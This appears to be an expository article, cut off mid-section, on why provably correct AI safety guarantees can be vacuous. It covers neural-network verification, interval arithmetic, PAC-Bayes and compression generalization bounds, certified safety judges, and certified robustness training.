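# When sound safety guarantees become vacuous, and what practitioners do about it

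## What it means for a true guarantee to say nothing

A safety guarantee for an AI system is a statement about how the system behaves, together with a mathematical proof of that statement. Engineers look for guarantees where testing covers too little. For example, they may want to know that no small change to a camera image will make a network misread a stop sign, or that a content filter will err on at most a certain share of new messages. But a guarantee can be correctly proved and still be useless. "This classifier errs on at most 100% of inputs" is true of every classifier. Researchers call a guarantee vacuous when it is true but rules out nothing that had not already been ruled out.

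Vacuous guarantees appear in fields as different as statistical learning theory and control engineering, and in recent proposals for AI systems that come with proofs of safety. They usually result from caution, because anyone who insists that a guarantee must never be false has to allow for some possibilities that cannot occur. With enough of these, the guarantee no longer rules anything out.

### Sound and complete

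Much of the vocabulary comes from formal verification, the branch of computer science that deals with proving properties of programs. Bollig (2026) explains in *Verification of Neural Networks* that it is hopeless to try to prove that, for example, an animal-recognition network is correct, because nobody can define mathematically when a picture shows a dog, and anyone who could would probably not need the network. Verification researchers therefore try to prove narrower properties. According to Albarghouthi (2021) in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, the most studied is robustness, which requires that small changes to an input leave the network's output the same. The formal statement of the property is the specification, and the set of changes it covers is the threat model.

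A verifier is a program that takes a network and a specification and returns "true", "false" or "unknown". *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) defines the two standard properties of a good verifier. It is sound if the network meets the specification whenever the verifier returns "true", and complete if it returns "true" whenever the network meets the specification.

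A verifier can be sound without being complete, or complete without being sound. A program that always returns "unknown" is sound, since it never certifies anything false, and a program that always returns "true" is complete. Szász and colleagues give a more realistic case, a method that searches for adversarial examples (inputs that an attacker has changed slightly so that the network mislabels them) and returns "true" if it finds none. The method is complete because the search cannot find an adversarial example when none exists, but it is not sound because the search may miss one that does exist. Some papers define soundness and completeness differently, so it helps to check each paper's definitions.

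Soundness matters for safety because a false "safe" is the serious mistake, but soundness alone is easy to achieve. A program that always returns "unknown" is sound because it never returns a false "safe".

### How a correct answer becomes a useless one

Albarghouthi has a tiny example of how looseness gets in. Take a network with one input, *x*. One node computes −*x*, and the output node adds *x* and −*x* together. The output is always 0. Now suppose *x* may lie anywhere between 0 and 1 and someone wants the range of possible outputs. Nobody can test infinitely many inputs, so the verifier pushes the whole interval through the network at once, using interval arithmetic:

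- the input is the interval [0, 1];
- the negating node turns it into [−1, 0];
- the output node adds the lower ends, 0 + (−1) = −1, and the upper ends, 1 + 0 = 1, which gives [−1, 1].

The true output, 0, lies between −1 and 1, so the answer is correct. It is an over-approximation, meaning a range that contains every possible outcome and usually some impossible ones. A bound is tight when it is close to the truth, and this one is very loose, since the computed range has width 2 and the true output is a single point. Intervals record the lowest and highest value at each node but not how the values relate, so the arithmetic at the output node allows *x* to be 1 on one incoming wire and 0 on the other.

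A richer representation removes this particular error. Zonotopes write each value as a centre plus multiples of shared unknowns. With *x* = 0.5 + 0.5ε, where ε lies between −1 and 1, the other wire carries −0.5 − 0.5ε, and the sum is exactly 0. But zonotopes lose precision in other places. Most of the networks in this literature use ReLU nodes, which output max(0, *z*) for an input *z*. If *z* ranges from −1 to 1, the true output ranges from 0 to 1, and plain intervals get that right. In Albarghouthi's worked example the zonotope for the same node stretches from −0.5 to 1, although a ReLU node never outputs a negative number. (In exchange, the zonotope keeps track of how output depends on input, which often pays off further along.)

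Whether the bound [−1, 1] is useful depends on the specification. If the output must stay below 5, the bound is enough to prove it. If the output must stay below 0.5, the verifier cannot exclude a value of 1, so it returns "unknown" even though the property holds by a wide margin.

The same thing happens in networks that people want to use. *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* (Mirman, Baader and Vechev, 2021) describes a small network that labels its input by the sign of the output. The network is robust on three separate input ranges, but interval arithmetic gives [−1, 1] for all three, so it cannot prove the label on any of them. The paper also reports that, for networks trained in the ordinary way, verifiers could certify only a small percentage of the images that resist attack.

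### The value at which a guarantee stops carrying information

Every kind of guarantee has a trivial value, which anyone could state without looking at the system.

| Guarantee | Statement | Trivial value |
|---|---|---|
| Generalization bound | The model's risk (its expected loss on new data, on a scale from 0 to 1) is at most *b* | *b* = 1 |
| Certified robustness | No change smaller than radius *r* alters the label of this input | *r* = 0 |
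| Reachability analysis | From these starting states, the system stays inside this set for a given time | A set that always touches the unsafe region |
| Harm bound | The probability that this action causes harm is at most *p* | *p* = 1 |
| Guardrail that uses a harm bound | Every permitted action has a low enough bound | No permitted actions at all |

Generalization bounds can exceed the trivial value of 100% error. Most add a penalty for the model's complexity to its empirical risk, the average loss on the data at hand, and that penalty can be greater than 1. *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022) illustrates this with a guarantee that a network will misclassify fewer than 500% of new handwritten digits. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) also gives an error limit above 100% as its example of a vacuous bound. Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2023), in *Fantastic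 Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found*, instead count a bound as vacuous if it implies nothing better than guessing labels at random. By that definition, a bound of 70% error is vacuous when there are two equally common labels, since random guessing has an expected error of 50%.

A vacuous certificate does not mean that a system is bad. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (Lamb, Torr and Rudner, 2026) computes bounds for safety judges, language models that label the responses of other models as safe or unsafe. Five judges were adapted with LoRA, a standard method that trains small add-on matrices and leaves the original model unchanged. On BeaverTails, a dataset of 300,567 examples, their certified error was 1.000. Versions with a far more compressed update had certified errors between 0.169 and 0.226, yet their error rates on test data were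 2.1 to 6.7 percentage points higher than those of the LoRA judges. The LoRA judges had vacuous certificates because the bound increases with description length (the number of bits needed to write down the update), and their updates took between 0.8 million and 28 million bits.

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a guardrail that rejects an AI system's action if an upper bound on its probability of harm is too high. The paper illustrates the idea with a committee of wise people whose theories all fit the available data. One member has the correct theory, but nobody knows which. Averaging the members' predictions could understate the harm, so the safe choice is the highest prediction, which is at least as high as the correct member's. (The actual method also weighs theories by plausibility, and its bounds hold only with some probability,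 which is generally lower for tighter bounds.) The drawback is that adding a theory can raise the maximum but never lower it. If, for every available action, some theory that fits the data predicts enough harm, the guardrail blocks everything, and the guarantee holds because the system does nothing.

### Three ways to be empty

So far "empty" has covered some rather different failures, and they call for different repairs.

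A bound can be too loose, like the certificate of 1.000. It is correct but too far from the actual value to be useful, and the remedy is a better analysis or a system that is easier to analyse.

A verifier can return "unknown", which gives the user no guarantee. The property may be false and the verifier found no counterexample, it may be true and the over-approximation was too coarse, or the verifier may have run out of time. The user can't tell from the output which of these happened, though more computation sometimes helps.

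A system can also satisfy the property trivially. Gastpar and colleagues mention a learning algorithm that ignores its data and always outputs the same fixed classifier. The classifier's training error is an excellent estimate of its error on new data, so it can be given a very tight guarantee even though it has learned nothing. If it also gives every input the same label, it is robust to every possible change to its input. A tighter guarantee would not help in either case, because the problem is the choice of property.

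### Non-vacuous is a low bar

A proof might show that a classifier errs on at most 40% of new inputs. With two equally common labels, this bound is non-vacuous because guessing errs half the time, but nobody would release a content filter to the public based on it. With a thousand equally common labels, guessing errs 99.9% of the time, so the same 40% bound would be impressive. Whether it is useful still depends on what someone has to decide and how many errors they can tolerate.

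In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) prove lower bounds on the accuracy of language models fine-tuned on tasks such as mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answer. Any bound above 0 is nontrivial, but a person deciding whether to adopt the fine-tuned model already has the base model, and a guaranteed accuracy of 30% is no reason to switch if the base model scores 35%. The reported bounds are informative for that decision because they exceed the base model's accuracy by 9–51%. They also lie within 6–11% of the accuracy measured for the fine-tuned models.

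Some researchers instead want a bound to help them understand why learning works. *How good is PAC-Bayes at explaining generalisation?* (2025) examines PAC-Bayes bounds, the family that includes both of these recent results, and argues that the non-vacuous ones often fail to explain why a model generalises well. Such a bound can still be useful for deciding whether to deploy the model.

### Why soundness pushes towards looseness

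A verifier could avoid the problem in the *x* − *x* example by computing the exact answer, which is possible in principle for ReLU networks. Each ReLU node is either active and passes its input on, or inactive and outputs 0. Fixing which nodes are active reduces the network to a set of linear equations and inequalities, and linear programming can then quickly check whether a forbidden output is possible. The difficulty is that a network with 300 ReLU nodes has 2³⁰⁰ patterns of active and inactive nodes, about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

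Clever algorithms skip most of those patterns in practice, but probably none can do so for every network. Deciding whether some permitted input leads to a forbidden output is NP-complete, which means that a fast method for this problem would give a fast method for every other problem in a large class. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists. The NP-completeness result appeared in 2017 in the paper that introduced Reluplex, an early exact verifier. Sälzer and Lange (2021) found flaws in the proof and repaired them in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*.

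The hardness half of the argument turns a logic puzzle into a network. The puzzle, 3SAT, asks whether some assignment of true and false to a set of variables satisfies a list of clauses with three terms each. Small groups of nodes imitate "and", "or" and "not", with 1 for true and 0 for false. Network inputs are real numbers, though, so something has to exclude values like 0.3. The original device for this let wrong values through. Sälzer and Lange replaced it with

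max(0, ½ − *x*) + max(0, *x* − ½) − ½,

which equals 0 only when *x* is exactly 0 or exactly 1. If the specification demands a 0 there, every input has to be a truth value, and an exact verifier for the network solves the puzzle.

The problem stays hard even for simple networks. Sälzer and Lange show that finding a violation is still NP-hard for networks with just one layer, and *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) proves it NP-complete for networks only four neurons wide. Certifying that no violation exists is the complementary problem, and *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) proves it coNP-hard, the counterpart of NP-hard, for networks with two layers. Putting a fixed limit on the number of ReLU nodes makes the problem solvable in polynomial time, but useful networks have a great many.

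Typical cases are easier than the worst case, and exact verifiers have improved. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019) notes that Reluplex could need several hours for a single input to a network of 300 neurons. Later tools became far more efficient by splitting the problem into easier pieces, a strategy called branch and bound, and running on graphics processors. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) still describes the same basic choice between a complete verifier, which faces exponential time in the worst case, and an incomplete one, which replaces the exact problem with an approximation that is easier to compute. A developer who insists on soundness for a large network will mostly have to over-approximate.

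Statistical guarantees are loose for another reason, which faster computers would not fix. The distribution of future data is unknown, so the bound must hold for every distribution that might be the real one. Gastpar and colleagues consider a class of models that can label some set of *d* points in every possible way, and a training set of at most *d*/2 examples. The training data then leave the labels of at least half of those points undetermined. The same data and learned model are compatible with both a low and a high true error, and a bound that covers both cases must be loose when the error is low. They prove that any estimate based only on the data and the model will miss the true error by roughly one eighth or more for a sizeable fraction of distributions, not just contrived ones. Tight bounds are still possible, but only with assumptions about the data or the learning algorithm.

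When a guarantee concerns the outside world, its designers often make it loose on purpose. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) proposes AI systems with a quantitative guarantee based on a specification, a verifier and a world model (a mathematical description of the environment). Where feasible, the world model should over-approximate the future effects that matter for safety, because leaving out a real danger would make the guarantee false. The imaginary dangers this adds leave the guarantee true but weaken it, and enough of them can make it useless.

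Practitioners have responded in five main ways. Learning theorists tighten generalization bounds, for instance by compressing what a model has learned. Robustness researchers train networks that can be certified by sound methods that need little computation. Engineers who compute reachable sets narrow the question until the answer is precise enough to use. Others accept a stated probability instead of certainty, and advocates of guaranteed safe AI try to build quantitative guarantees for whole systems. Practitioners disagree about how anyone would notice that a guarantee is loose, whether authors report it, whether the tight guarantees cover enough to matter, and whether tools labeled "sound" are sound on real hardware. Some drop soundness deliberately, with or without saying so. All of this work also faces an older doubt about whether a user learns more from a proved bound than from a careful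 test.

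## Tightening the bound: generalization guarantees

Many learning theorists regard a vacuous generalization bound as a fault in the mathematics, to be fixed with a better theorem. Networks with millions of weights make few errors on new data, so a theorem that allows them an error rate of 500% must have left out something about the network, the training or the data. A vacuous bound is equally true of a network that has learned nothing, and *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks* (Dziugaite and Roy, 2017) argues that any explanation of why networks generalize logically needs a non-vacuous one.

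Some of the looseness in generalization bounds is an artefact of how a network's weights are scaled. Rouchouse, Gonon and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds*, consider a network with a single hidden node, which outputs *w*₂ · max(0, *w*₁*x*). Doubling *w*₁ and halving *w*₂ leaves the output the same for every input. But the usual complexity penalty depends on the weights themselves, and further rescaling can make it arbitrarily large. The researchers wrote an algorithm that looks for the scaling with the smallest penalty. In their experiments on image classifiers, it typically halved the bounds and made some vacuous ones non-vacuous, without changing what the networks computed.

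### Why counting parameters gives errors above 100%

Suppose someone picks a classifier before seeing any data and then measures its error on *n* examples. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, limits how misleading that measurement can be. With probability at least 1 − δ, the risk exceeds the measured error by at most

√[ln(1/δ) / 2*n*].

For 792 examples and 95% confidence (δ = 0.05) this is about 0.04.

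Training breaks the argument, because the algorithm picks the classifier after looking at the data and may pick one that suits those particular examples by luck. The usual repair is to make the bound hold for every classifier that the algorithm might have picked. If there are *K* of them, each gets a failure allowance of δ/*K*, and the penalty becomes

√[(ln *K* + ln(1/δ)) / 2*n*].

Even a small neural network with 471,000 weights, stored as 32-bit numbers, takes about 15 million bits to write down, so *K*, the number of such networks, is about 2 to the power of 15 million. With 55,000 training examples, the penalty is 9.7. The theorem then guarantees only that the error rate is below the training error plus 970 percentage points.

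A subtler count is the VC dimension, the largest number of points that a class of models can label in every possible way. It does not help much with neural networks, because their VC dimension is usually at least as large as their number of parameters. Bounds based on it therefore stay vacuous until the examples outnumber the parameters. Dziugaite and Roy note that on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, 72 nodes in the first hidden layer are already enough to make such a bound vacuous.

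### Prior, posterior and KL divergence

Nobody has to split the failure allowance equally. A theorist may give each classifier *h* its own share *P*(*h*), as long as the shares add up to at most 1 and do not depend on the data. The penalty for *h* is then

√[(ln(1/*P*(*h*)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2*n*],

which is small for classifiers with a large share. The shares make up the prior. A prior that favours the wrong classifiers makes the bound loose but never false, so the theorist is free to guess.

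PAC-Bayes bounds extend this to randomized classifiers. (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct".) After training, the theorist chooses a second distribution *Q*, the posterior, and the system makes each prediction with a classifier drawn afresh from *Q*. Despite the names, *Q* need not come from Bayes's rule. The penalty depends on how far *Q* has moved from *P*, measured by the Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence:

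KL(*Q*‖*P*) = the average of ln(*Q*(*h*)/*P*(*h*)) over classifiers *h* drawn from *Q*.

The divergence is 0 if the two distributions are identical and grows as *Q* concentrates on classifiers to which *P* gave little weight. The square-root form of the bound states that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

risk(*Q*) ≤ empirical risk(*Q*) + √[(KL(*Q*‖*P*) + ln((2 + √(2*n*))/δ)) / 2*n*].

The bound holds for every *Q* at once, so we can choose *Q* after seeing the data. If *Q* puts all its weight on a single classifier *h*, the divergence is ln(1/*P*(*h*)), as before.

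A better prior can tighten the bound a great deal. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* searches for prompts that detect hate speech, using at most 160 labelled examples. The classifier is a language model that follows a written prompt, and the prior is the probability that a language model assigns to the prompt's wording. With an uninformed prior, the best bound on the error was 0.882, at 90% confidence. When the prior was conditioned on a sentence saying the prompt would be about classifying hate speech, the search selected "Is this hate speech?", with a bound of 0.468 and a test error of 0.112. Part of the improvement came from a larger sample, but at equal sample sizes the bound still fell from 0.734 to 0.468.

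### From two hidden nodes to two million weights

In 2001, Langford and Caruana computed non-vacuous PAC-Bayes bounds for neural networks with two hidden nodes, trained on several hundred examples. As Dziugaite and Roy describe the method, Langford and Caruana measured how far each trained weight could move on its own before the training error rose by more than about one percentage point. They then made *Q* a bell curve centred on the trained weights, wider for the weights that could move further. A network that works across a region of weights needs less precision to specify, so *Q* can stay closer to a broad prior.

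The method fails for large networks, where most weights hardly matter on their own and testing them one at a time gives little information. Dziugaite and Roy instead minimized the bound. They trained networks to tell the digits 0–4 from 5–9 on 55,000 MNIST images, then ran gradient descent again to adjust the centre and width of *Q*, reducing the sum of training error and penalty. They centred the prior on the random initial weights.

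| Hidden layers | Weights | Test error, original network | Test error, randomized network | Bound on randomized network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of 600 nodes | 471,000 | 1.8% | 3.4% | 16.1% |
| Three of 600 | 1,193,000 | 1.3% | 3.2% | 20.1% |
| Two of 1,200 | 2,384,000 | 1.5% | 3.5% | 22.3% |
| One of 600, random labels | 472,000 | 50.8% | 50.3% | 135.2% |

The bounds are five to six times the error they bound, which is loose by any practical standard. But the VC dimension of the same networks may be between 26 million and 187 million, and bounds based on it are vacuous by orders of magnitude. In the last row, the researchers replaced the labels with coin flips. The network memorized them almost perfectly, and the bound rose above 100%, as it should for a network that has learned nothing that generalizes. The KL divergence was 201,131, compared with 5,144 for the same architecture trained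 on real labels.

Part of the improvement came from a sharper inequality. For the first network in the table, the square-root form gives a bound of about 24%. Dziugaite and Roy reported 16.1% because they used a version of the theorem that must be solved numerically but is much tighter when the training error is near zero.

### Why uniform convergence may have to fail

Other researchers were meanwhile replacing parameter counts with norms, which measure the size of the weights or how far they have moved in training. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, found something odd about the resulting bounds. They trained a five-layer network on MNIST subsets of different sizes. More data reduced the test error, but it increased the norms so much that the bounds went up, by about 60% for each doubling of the data. (With larger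 training batches the bounds behaved better.)

Nagarajan and Kolter attribute the problem to uniform convergence, the technique of proving that measured and true error are close for all classifiers in a class at once. The count of *K* classifiers above is the simplest case. They prove that the bound can be vacuous even when the class includes only classifiers that training would produce, all of which may be highly accurate.

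Their example is a linear classifier. Each input has a few coordinates that determine the label and many more that are pure noise. Training takes a single gradient step from zero, so the classifier's weights are the sum of the training inputs, each multiplied by its label of +1 or −1.

- On a training example, the useful coordinates contribute 4 towards the correct label and the memorized noise contributes about 32 more.
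- On a new example, the noise contributes almost nothing, so the 4 decides and the classifier is nearly always right.
- On a training example with the sign of its noise reversed, the useful coordinates contribute 4 and the noise about −32, so the classifier is wrong.

Reversing the noise in the training set therefore produces a data set on which this very good classifier misclassifies every example. Because the noise is symmetric, the reversed data set is exactly as probable as the original. A uniform convergence bound may exclude a collection of data sets with total probability δ, but the collection must be the same for all classifiers, and it is too small to include one data set from every such pair. Among the remaining data sets, there is therefore at least one on which some classifier with almost no true error gets every example wrong, so the guaranteed gap is close to 1.

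Nagarajan and Kolter saw the same effect in an ordinary ReLU network with 100,000 hidden nodes, trained to tell apart two concentric spheres in 1,000 dimensions. Test error fell as the training set grew, but when they moved each training point to the other sphere and switched its label, the network misclassified every point in the resulting data set. They also show that the argument applies to standard PAC-Bayes bounds. It doesn't apply to training with explicit regularization, such as a penalty on large weights. It also shows only that the technique can fail, since nobody has proved that networks used in practice behave like the example.

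Dziugaite and Roy got their bounds by certifying a randomized network, and Nagarajan and Kolter conjecture that randomizing or compressing a network suppresses the memorized noise. In the linear example, deleting the noise weights leaves a tiny classifier with small error and a good bound. That bound applies to the tiny classifier, and no uniform convergence argument can extend it to the original.

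### Compression bounds, step by step

Later work mostly accepted that trade and looked for the smallest description of a model that still performs well. In *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization* (2022), Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues report that networks trained on structured data are far more compressible than anyone had shown, and argue that compression alone explains many facts about how networks generalize.

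A compression bound works as follows.

1. Before seeing the data, fix a decoder, which is a program that turns strings of bits into models.
2. Train a model, round its weights to a few permitted values, and write it as the shortest string that the decoder can read.
3. Use a prior that gives each model a share of at least 2 to the power of minus its description length. The shares must add up to at most 1, which they do if no string is the beginning of another. A short header stating the length takes care of that.
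4. Let *Q* put all its weight on the one trained model. The KL divergence is then at most the number of bits times ln 2, or about 0.69 per bit.

Ignoring small terms, the penalty is √(0.35 × bits / *n*), so keeping it to 0.1 requires about 35 examples per bit. Ordinary networks have many bits per example, so their bounds are vacuous.

Lotfi and colleagues applied the method to language models in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023). They trained a GPT-2 architecture on web text using SubLoRA, a compressed training method that confines LoRA's add-on matrices to a small random subspace. Their best bound on the error in predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) was 96.17%. LoRA alone gave a bound of 100%, and random guessing has an error rate of 99.99%. If a prediction counts as correct whenever the right token is among the model's top 100, the bound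 improves to 58.72%. These guarantees are valid but too weak to justify deploying a model.

### What eighty bits cost

Llama Guard 3 8B, one of the safety judges that Lamb and colleagues adapt, has 32 layers. In its smallest form, their adaptation method, LoRA-GT, learns one number per layer and rounds it to −1, 0 or 1. Each rounded number takes 2 bits, so the 32 layers take 64 bits. All the layers share one 16-bit scale factor, which turns these values back into usable weights and brings the total to 80 bits. The method they started from stores a separate scale factor for every layer, so its description takes 64 + 32 × 16 = 576 bits, 512 of which are for scale factors.

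With 792 labelled examples and 95% confidence, the square-root form gives these penalties:

| Step | 80-bit update | 576-bit update |
|---|---|---|
| Add the header that states the length | 91 bits | 592 bits |
| Multiply by ln 2 | 63.1 | 410.3 |
| Add ln((2 + √1584)/0.05), about 6.7 | 69.8 | 417.1 |
| Divide by 2 × 792 | 0.044 | 0.263 |
| Take the square root | 0.21 | 0.51 |

If the judge errs on 15% of the 792 examples, the short description guarantees a risk of at most 36%. The long description guarantees only a risk of at most 66%, which is higher than the 50% expected from tossing a coin.

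The published certificates also count the few bits needed to record the random seed and the researchers' chosen settings, and they use a sharper inequality. For this judge on Egida, a set of jailbreak attempts with 792 training examples, the certified error is 0.382 and the test error is 0.143.

Lamb and colleagues tested five judges on four datasets, with two ways of scoring errors. LoRA-GT had the tightest certificate in all 40 combinations, and standard LoRA's was always vacuous. This was true even on BeaverTails, the largest dataset, where standard LoRA's shortest updates carry a square-root penalty of about 0.96. LoRA-GT's certificates there were much tighter, but its test error was a few points higher.

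The loss of accuracy was sometimes much larger. On the Aegis dataset, the smaller Llama Guard judge erred on 11.8% of test examples with LoRA and 28.2% with LoRA-GT. Lamb and colleagues describe the loss as generally slight, which is fair for most of their results, but it would matter to someone who needed that judge.

In these experiments, replacing the square-root form with the sharper inequality tightened the certificates by about 0.015 on average. Almost all the rest of the improvement came from having the model learn fewer bits. Rounding to 2 bits gave the best average certificates on the two small datasets, but 4 bits did better on the two large ones, because with plenty of examples a few extra bits loosen the certificates less than the errors from coarse rounding do.

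### Models that write their answers

A judge gives one verdict per input, whereas the language models of Zhu and colleagues write whole solutions, so the score depends on a long series of random token choices. The standard argument holds only if this randomness is independent of the model, but here the model's own probabilities determine it.

Zhu and colleagues get around this with the Gumbel-max trick. They add a separate random number, drawn from a fixed distribution, to every token's score and take the token with the highest total. This gives each token exactly the same probability as ordinary sampling. All the randomness now comes from numbers that one could draw in advance, and given those numbers, the answer is a fixed function of the prompt. The compression argument then applies, with the penalty multiplied by 1 + 1/√*k*, where *k* is the number of sampled answers per prompt. They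 used 64 answers, so the factor is 1.125.

Zhu and colleagues also exploit the fact that the bound depends only on the final model's description length and score, not on how they found the model. They can therefore explore with a large model update and compute the bound for a tiny one. They first train a teacher by reinforcement learning with ordinary LoRA. A student with a minimal add-on then learns from the teacher's token-by-token feedback on the student's own answers, and the researchers round the student's weights to five levels. Training the small version directly gave bounds 15% lower on average than training it with the teacher.

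The students kept 84–97% of the teachers' accuracy, and their updates were on average 14,796 times more compressible. The 6–11% gap between guaranteed and measured accuracy is relative to these students. Someone who would otherwise have deployed the teacher loses more accuracy, because distillation and rounding reduced it by a further 6–11% in three of the four subject areas. The method also needs a lot of data. The training sets held about 439,000 to 2.5 million problems with checkable answers.

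### Which model has the guarantee?

Critics can accept every theorem in this work and still object that the guarantees cover the wrong model. Dziugaite and Roy certify a network with random weights, and the compression papers certify a compressed version of the model people wanted to use. *Position* (2025), a paper on how fragile measures of generalization are, makes this objection to Lotfi and colleagues' 2022 bounds. Modern networks often have almost no training error, but their compressed versions may have considerably more. A bound that becomes tight by accepting that extra error arguably measures the quality of the compression scheme and does little to explain why the original network generalizes.

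This objection is serious for anyone who wants an explanation, but anyone who wants a guarantee can easily answer it by deploying the compressed model. Lamb and colleagues do this. Their *Q* is a single fixed judge, and the certificate applies to the judge that would actually run. The drawback is higher test error.

The treatment of the pretrained base model looks more like a trick. Llama Guard 3 8B has eight billion weights, and the bound counts none of them. This is legitimate, because the base model is part of the decoder, and the decoder only has to be independent of the examples used to compute the bound. The certificate still covers the errors of the whole judge. It does mean, though, that 80 bits describe a small adjustment to a judge that was already good. Lotfi and colleagues' language-model bounds cover pretraining itself, and they barely beat guessing. (The tasks differ too much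 for a direct comparison, since a judge chooses between two labels and GPT-2 among tens of thousands of tokens.)

The independence condition is also hard to check. Egida, BeaverTails and the other datasets are public, and companies train base models on huge collections of text. If that text included the examples, the base model was not fixed independently of them and the theorem does not apply. Lamb and colleagues write that they know of no such overlap, and an outsider can say little more than that.

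The certificates also assume that future data come from the same distribution as the sample. For a safety judge, that distribution depends on the model under supervision, its settings and its users. Alpaca-7B, a small language model, wrote the responses in BeaverTails, so the certificates on that dataset apply to a judge that monitors Alpaca-7B. The responses in Egida come from a mixture of ten models, and the certificate holds for the mixture but not for any one of them. A certificate can cover hostile prompts, as it does on Egida, provided that future attacks resemble the ones in the sample. Attackers who change their methods in response to the judge would break the assumption.

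When the distribution changes, practitioners can compute the certificate again. Lamb and colleagues point out that for an existing judge this takes one pass over a labelled sample from the new distribution. Zhu and colleagues prove a version for new distributions that has no compression penalty, because the model was fixed before anyone collected the new sample. But there is no guarantee until someone notices the change and labels the new data.

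### Certifying the original through a surrogate

Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026), in *Bound to Disagree*, answer the complaint about the wrong model more directly. They leave the original network alone and train a second, simpler model, the surrogate, for which a tight bound is available. Whenever the original is wrong, either the surrogate is wrong as well or the two disagree. Therefore

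risk(original) ≤ risk(surrogate) + the probability that the two disagree.

A compression or PAC-Bayes bound limits the surrogate's risk. Checking whether two models agree doesn't require labels, so the probability that the surrogate and the original model disagree can be estimated from fresh unlabeled inputs, which are usually easy to get.

In Nagarajan and Kolter's linear example, this approach succeeds where uniform convergence fails. The tiny classifier without the noise weights has a good bound. The full classifier gets one too, because the comparison uses fresh inputs, on which the two classifiers nearly always agree.

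On real networks the results are non-vacuous but still loose. Bazinet and colleagues certified an unmodified image classifier on CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes), where its test error was 5.84%. A norm-based bound gave a percentage with 22 digits, and another existing method gave 90.58%, slightly worse than random guessing. A PAC-Bayes surrogate gave 28.13%, and a compressed surrogate gave 35.06%, all at 99% confidence. For a smaller network on MNIST, with a test error of 0.50%, the compressed surrogate gave 3.45%.

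More unlabelled data would close only part of the gap. The compressed CIFAR-10 surrogate had a test error of 14.95%, about nine points above the original's, so the two must disagree on at least about 9% of inputs. Adding that to the surrogate's own error gives 24%, and no bound that uses this surrogate is likely to be much lower. A better surrogate would help, but it usually takes more bits to describe. Bazinet and colleagues had already pretrained their surrogate on half of the training data, which the bound does not count, and found that the compressed part then improved the surrogate only marginally, if at all. Their tightest result on CIFAR-10, 17.36%, came from a surrogate trained on a random portion of the data. That surrogate's own guarantee is based on its error on the rest of the data, as in an ordinary held-out test.

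## Training systems that can be proved robust

The tightest generalization bounds usually cover a model that was simplified so it could be certified. Researchers in certified robustness similarly change the network, but they do so from the start, because they think bounds on ordinary networks are loose when the networks weren't built to be analysed.

In *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, De Palma (2026) trained a CIFAR-10 classifier by adversarial training. At each step, an attack looks for a small change to the training image that raises the network's error, and the network learns from the changed image. This network labelled 88.2% of test images correctly, and 73.3% stayed correct under AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks. But a modern verifier, with up to ten minutes per image, could prove robustness for only 1.2% of the 500 images tried. For a second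 network of the same design, trained to be verifiable, the verifier could prove robustness for 64.4%, but accuracy on unchanged images was lower, at 81.6%.

Robustness has an exact meaning here. Take an input *x* and a radius ε. The perturbation ball is the set of all inputs *x*′ with ‖*x*′ − *x*‖ ≤ ε, and the network is robust at *x* if it gives every input in the ball the same label. Researchers mostly measure the distance in one of two ways:

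- The ℓ∞ distance is the largest change to any single number in the input. A radius of 8/255 lets every colour value in an image move by up to 8 of its 255 brightness steps, all at once.
- The ℓ2 distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so a large change to one pixel leaves less for the others.

Real attackers may not stay inside such a ball. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the network labels correctly and the verifier proves robust. The trivial baseline on CIFAR-10 is 10%, because a classifier that gives every image the same label reaches that certified accuracy at any radius.

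### Intervals, lines and case splits

A network with two inputs and two hidden nodes is enough to compare the main methods:

*h*₁ = max(0, *x*₁ + *x*₂)

*h*₂ = max(0, *x*₁ − *x*₂)

*m* = *h*₁ − *h*₂ + 2.2

The output *m* is the margin, the score of the correct label minus the score of the other one, so the network predicts the correct label as long as *m* is positive. Let the input be (1, 0) and the ℓ∞ radius 1. Then *x*₁ lies between 0 and 2, and *x*₂ between −1 and 1. The lowest margin in this ball is 0.2, so the network is robust.

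Interval bound propagation, or IBP, applies the interval arithmetic from the *x* − *x* example layer by layer:

- The sums *x*₁ + *x*₂ and *x*₁ − *x*₂ each range from −1 to 3.
- After the ReLU step, *h*₁ and *h*₂ each range from 0 to 3.
- The lowest margin is then 0 − 3 + 2.2 = −0.8, and the highest is 3 − 0 + 2.2 = 5.2.

The true range of the margin is 0.2 to 4.2. The first two steps are exact, and the last one adds all the excess width. The only input for which *h*₂ is 3 is (2, −1), where *h*₁ is 1, but the interval calculation combines *h*₂ = 3 with *h*₁ = 0. In a deep network, later layers start from ranges that are already too wide, and the errors accumulate. But IBP tracks only two numbers per node instead of one, so it takes roughly as much computation as running the network twice.

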